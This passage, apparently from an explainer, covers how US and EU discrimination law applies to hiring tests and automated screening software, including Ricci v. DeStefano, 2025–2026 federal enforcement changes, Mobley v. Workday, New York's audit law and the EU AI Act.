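If Blue and Green stand for races or sexes, the method in the second row is the one the 1991 Act most clearly forbids, even though it passes the four-fifths rule. The work test still fails that rule, but it produces more good hires than ranking and treats everyone alike. An employer that knew of such a test and refused to use it would have a weak case at the third step if the test was cheap.

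### Ricci v. DeStefano

An employer that discovers a disparity after the fact can risk one kind of claim by trying to avoid the other. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams developed with expert help. *Don’t let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) reports the results.

| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
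|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58% | – |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% | – |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |

Every ratio is well below 0.8, but with so few candidates, a few results can change a ratio a lot. If two more of the eight Black candidates had passed the captain's exam, their ratio would have been 0.98.

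The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the exam results. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that discarding the results because of the race of those who passed was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Unequal pass rates weren't enough, because the exams might have been job-related and no one had shown that an equally good alternative existed.

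The ruling makes timing important. The Court said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. For screening software, this suggests comparing several models before anyone applies, rather than rescoring applicants when the shortlist looks unbalanced.

Employers can face government scrutiny both for racial disparities in hiring and for plans to increase a racial group's representation. The Labor Department's contractor-compliance office questioned Microsoft's plan to double the number of Black managers and senior staff because it might discriminate by race. At about the same time, the office announced that Microsoft would pay $3 million to settle concerns about hiring disparities affecting Asian applicants.

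Salem and colleagues think an employer can avoid the trap by drawing lots among candidates whose scores differ by less than the margin of error, as in the partial lotteries described earlier. Employers have long used a similar method called banding, which treats scores within a certain range as ties.

This seems sound as long as the margin of error is the same for everyone. But the paper also proposes wider margins for groups that the model predicts less accurately. In its example, a nonbinary candidate has a range of 80–90 because the training data include few nonbinary people, and so can't be ranked below a man with a range of 85–87. The wider margin may be statistically justified, but the man could argue that the employer has altered the results on the basis of sex, which the 1991 Act forbids.

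### Federal policy since 2025

The Trump administration has moved federal enforcement away from disparate-impact claims without changing the statute. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to stop relying on them. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced it would end its disparate-impact investigations, as Representative Bobby Scott noted in a letter to its chair. The agency's enforcement plan now prioritizes disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

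The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 supplied the legal theory. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to hire by race to avoid liability. It treats disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related, and it requires employers to have only a rational business purpose. An applicant who proposes an alternative must, under the opinion, prove that it would work equally well, taking cost into account.

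Our employer would win easily under this standard, perhaps without any study of whether its score predicts performance. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study relating test scores to job performance, a burden the opinion treats as unlawful. Many small employers would find that much documentation unmanageable, but a presumption in favour of every aptitude test also leaves employers with much less pressure to find out whether a test works.

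Even the work test could be unlawful under the opinion, which treats a neutral practice as intentional discrimination against the group it disadvantages if the employer adopted the practice to change the racial balance. An employer that introduced the test to hire more Greens might therefore be liable, though one that introduced it to find more good workers should be safe.

According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders have objected that the Justice Department's opinion rests on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and ignores how the majority reconciled disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Private and state-law claims remain available (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). So an employer that relies on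 the new federal policy can still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant.

Voluntary preferences have also become riskier. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court allowed employers to consider race or sex under limited plans to correct imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. In the second case, *Johnson v. Transportation Agency*, the employer had promoted a woman who scored 73 in an interview over a man who scored 75. Those rulings still stand, but the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on such plans, effective 6 July 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

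The four-fifths rule may lose its official backing. The EEOC has sent its plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but none appears to have been published by early December. The EEOC expects no effect on how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Courts could also keep using the ratio, since it is only a calculation.

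Regulators may also have less data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workforce by race, sex and job category. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60*). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Opponents replied that the agency would lose its main way to spot patterns that no single applicant can see. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they don't show selection rates, but they help the agency decide where to investigate.

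### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on screening software is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been turned down every time. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that a vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, and in 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

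On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed most of the newer claims to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination law doesn't cover people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the law can cover them because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. A further hearing is set for March 2027.

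Workday calls the allegations false and says its technology considers qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. If that is true, it is a strong defense against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against one of disparate impact, which a system that ignores those traits can still cause. An employment gap, for example, may slightly predict performance but may also result from an illness.

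So far the court has decided only which claims may continue, and nobody has proved that the software discriminates. The federal retreat may affect the case less than it seems, because private plaintiffs brought it and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion.

### New York City and the states

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor groups candidates by sex, race and combinations of the two, then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so our employer could publish its ratio of 0.4 and keep ranking candidates as before, though someone might then use the figure to sue it.

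Researchers who checked 391 employers in early 2024 found audit reports from only 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's inspectors had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

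Illinois goes further and, since January 2026, has forbidden employers to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its existing discrimination law to automated systems and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. Colorado will require demographic workforce reports from July 2027, and Littler, an employment law firm, notes that this duty continues even if the federal one ends. An employer that recruits nationally may therefore have to keep measuring disparities that the federal government no longer wants to track.

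### The European Union

EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. EU law sets no four-fifths threshold for that disadvantage. The necessity test is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's rational purpose test, because a court can consider whether a less harmful method would have achieved the same aim.

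The EU permits more positive action than current US policy does, but it limits how far group equality can displace merit. The Court of Justice set these limits in three cases about preferences for women. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women when candidates were equally qualified. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted such a preference where the employer also had to consider reasons specific to the male candidate. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

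If our employer had only 50 posts and the Greens were women, it could favour the 20 high-scoring Greens over equally qualified Blues, provided it considered each case individually. It could not hire low-scoring Greens ahead of high-scoring Blues, so with 70 posts it could not lawfully aim for either equal group rates or equal error rates. European law lets employers use group equality to choose among equally qualified people, much as an employer who hires on merit would use need.

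The EU's AI Act adds duties about process for systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, which it classifies as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign trained staff to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025.

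The Act doesn't specify which fairness criterion a provider should check. It lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider may therefore measure unequal error rates, but an employer that corrected them by setting a separate cut-off for each group would probably be discriminating directly.

### Where the law makes room for need

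Neither US nor EU employment law treats poverty as a protected characteristic. Both address need through duties and preferences for particular groups, and most of these still require competence. In both the US and the EU, an employer must make reasonable adjustments for a disabled applicant, but needn't hire one who couldn't do the job even with them. US federal contractors must also take positive steps to recruit qualified disabled people and veterans. HR Daily Advisor reports that in August 2026 the Labor Department ended contractors' duty to prepare affirmative action plans for race and sex, and substantially revised the disability rules without abolishing them. Germany's disability quota, described earlier, goes further than the US rules.

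Legislatures can allow hiring preferences that an employer would find hard to defend on its own. Massachusetts once ranked every qualified veteran above all other candidates for civil service jobs, which excluded nearly all women from the best posts. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1979 because the state hadn't adopted it to exclude women.

A private employer that gave all 70 posts to people in hardship would have no such protection. It would fail the four-fifths rule, this time to the Blues' disadvantage, and disparate-impact law covers majority and minority groups alike. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related, but a person's debts are weak evidence of how well she would work.

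Using need as a tie-breaker is much safer. In the earlier case with only 50 posts, it would raise the Greens' selection rate from 0.40 of the Blues', under a lottery among the high scorers, to 0.47. Everyone hired would still have scored 0.8.
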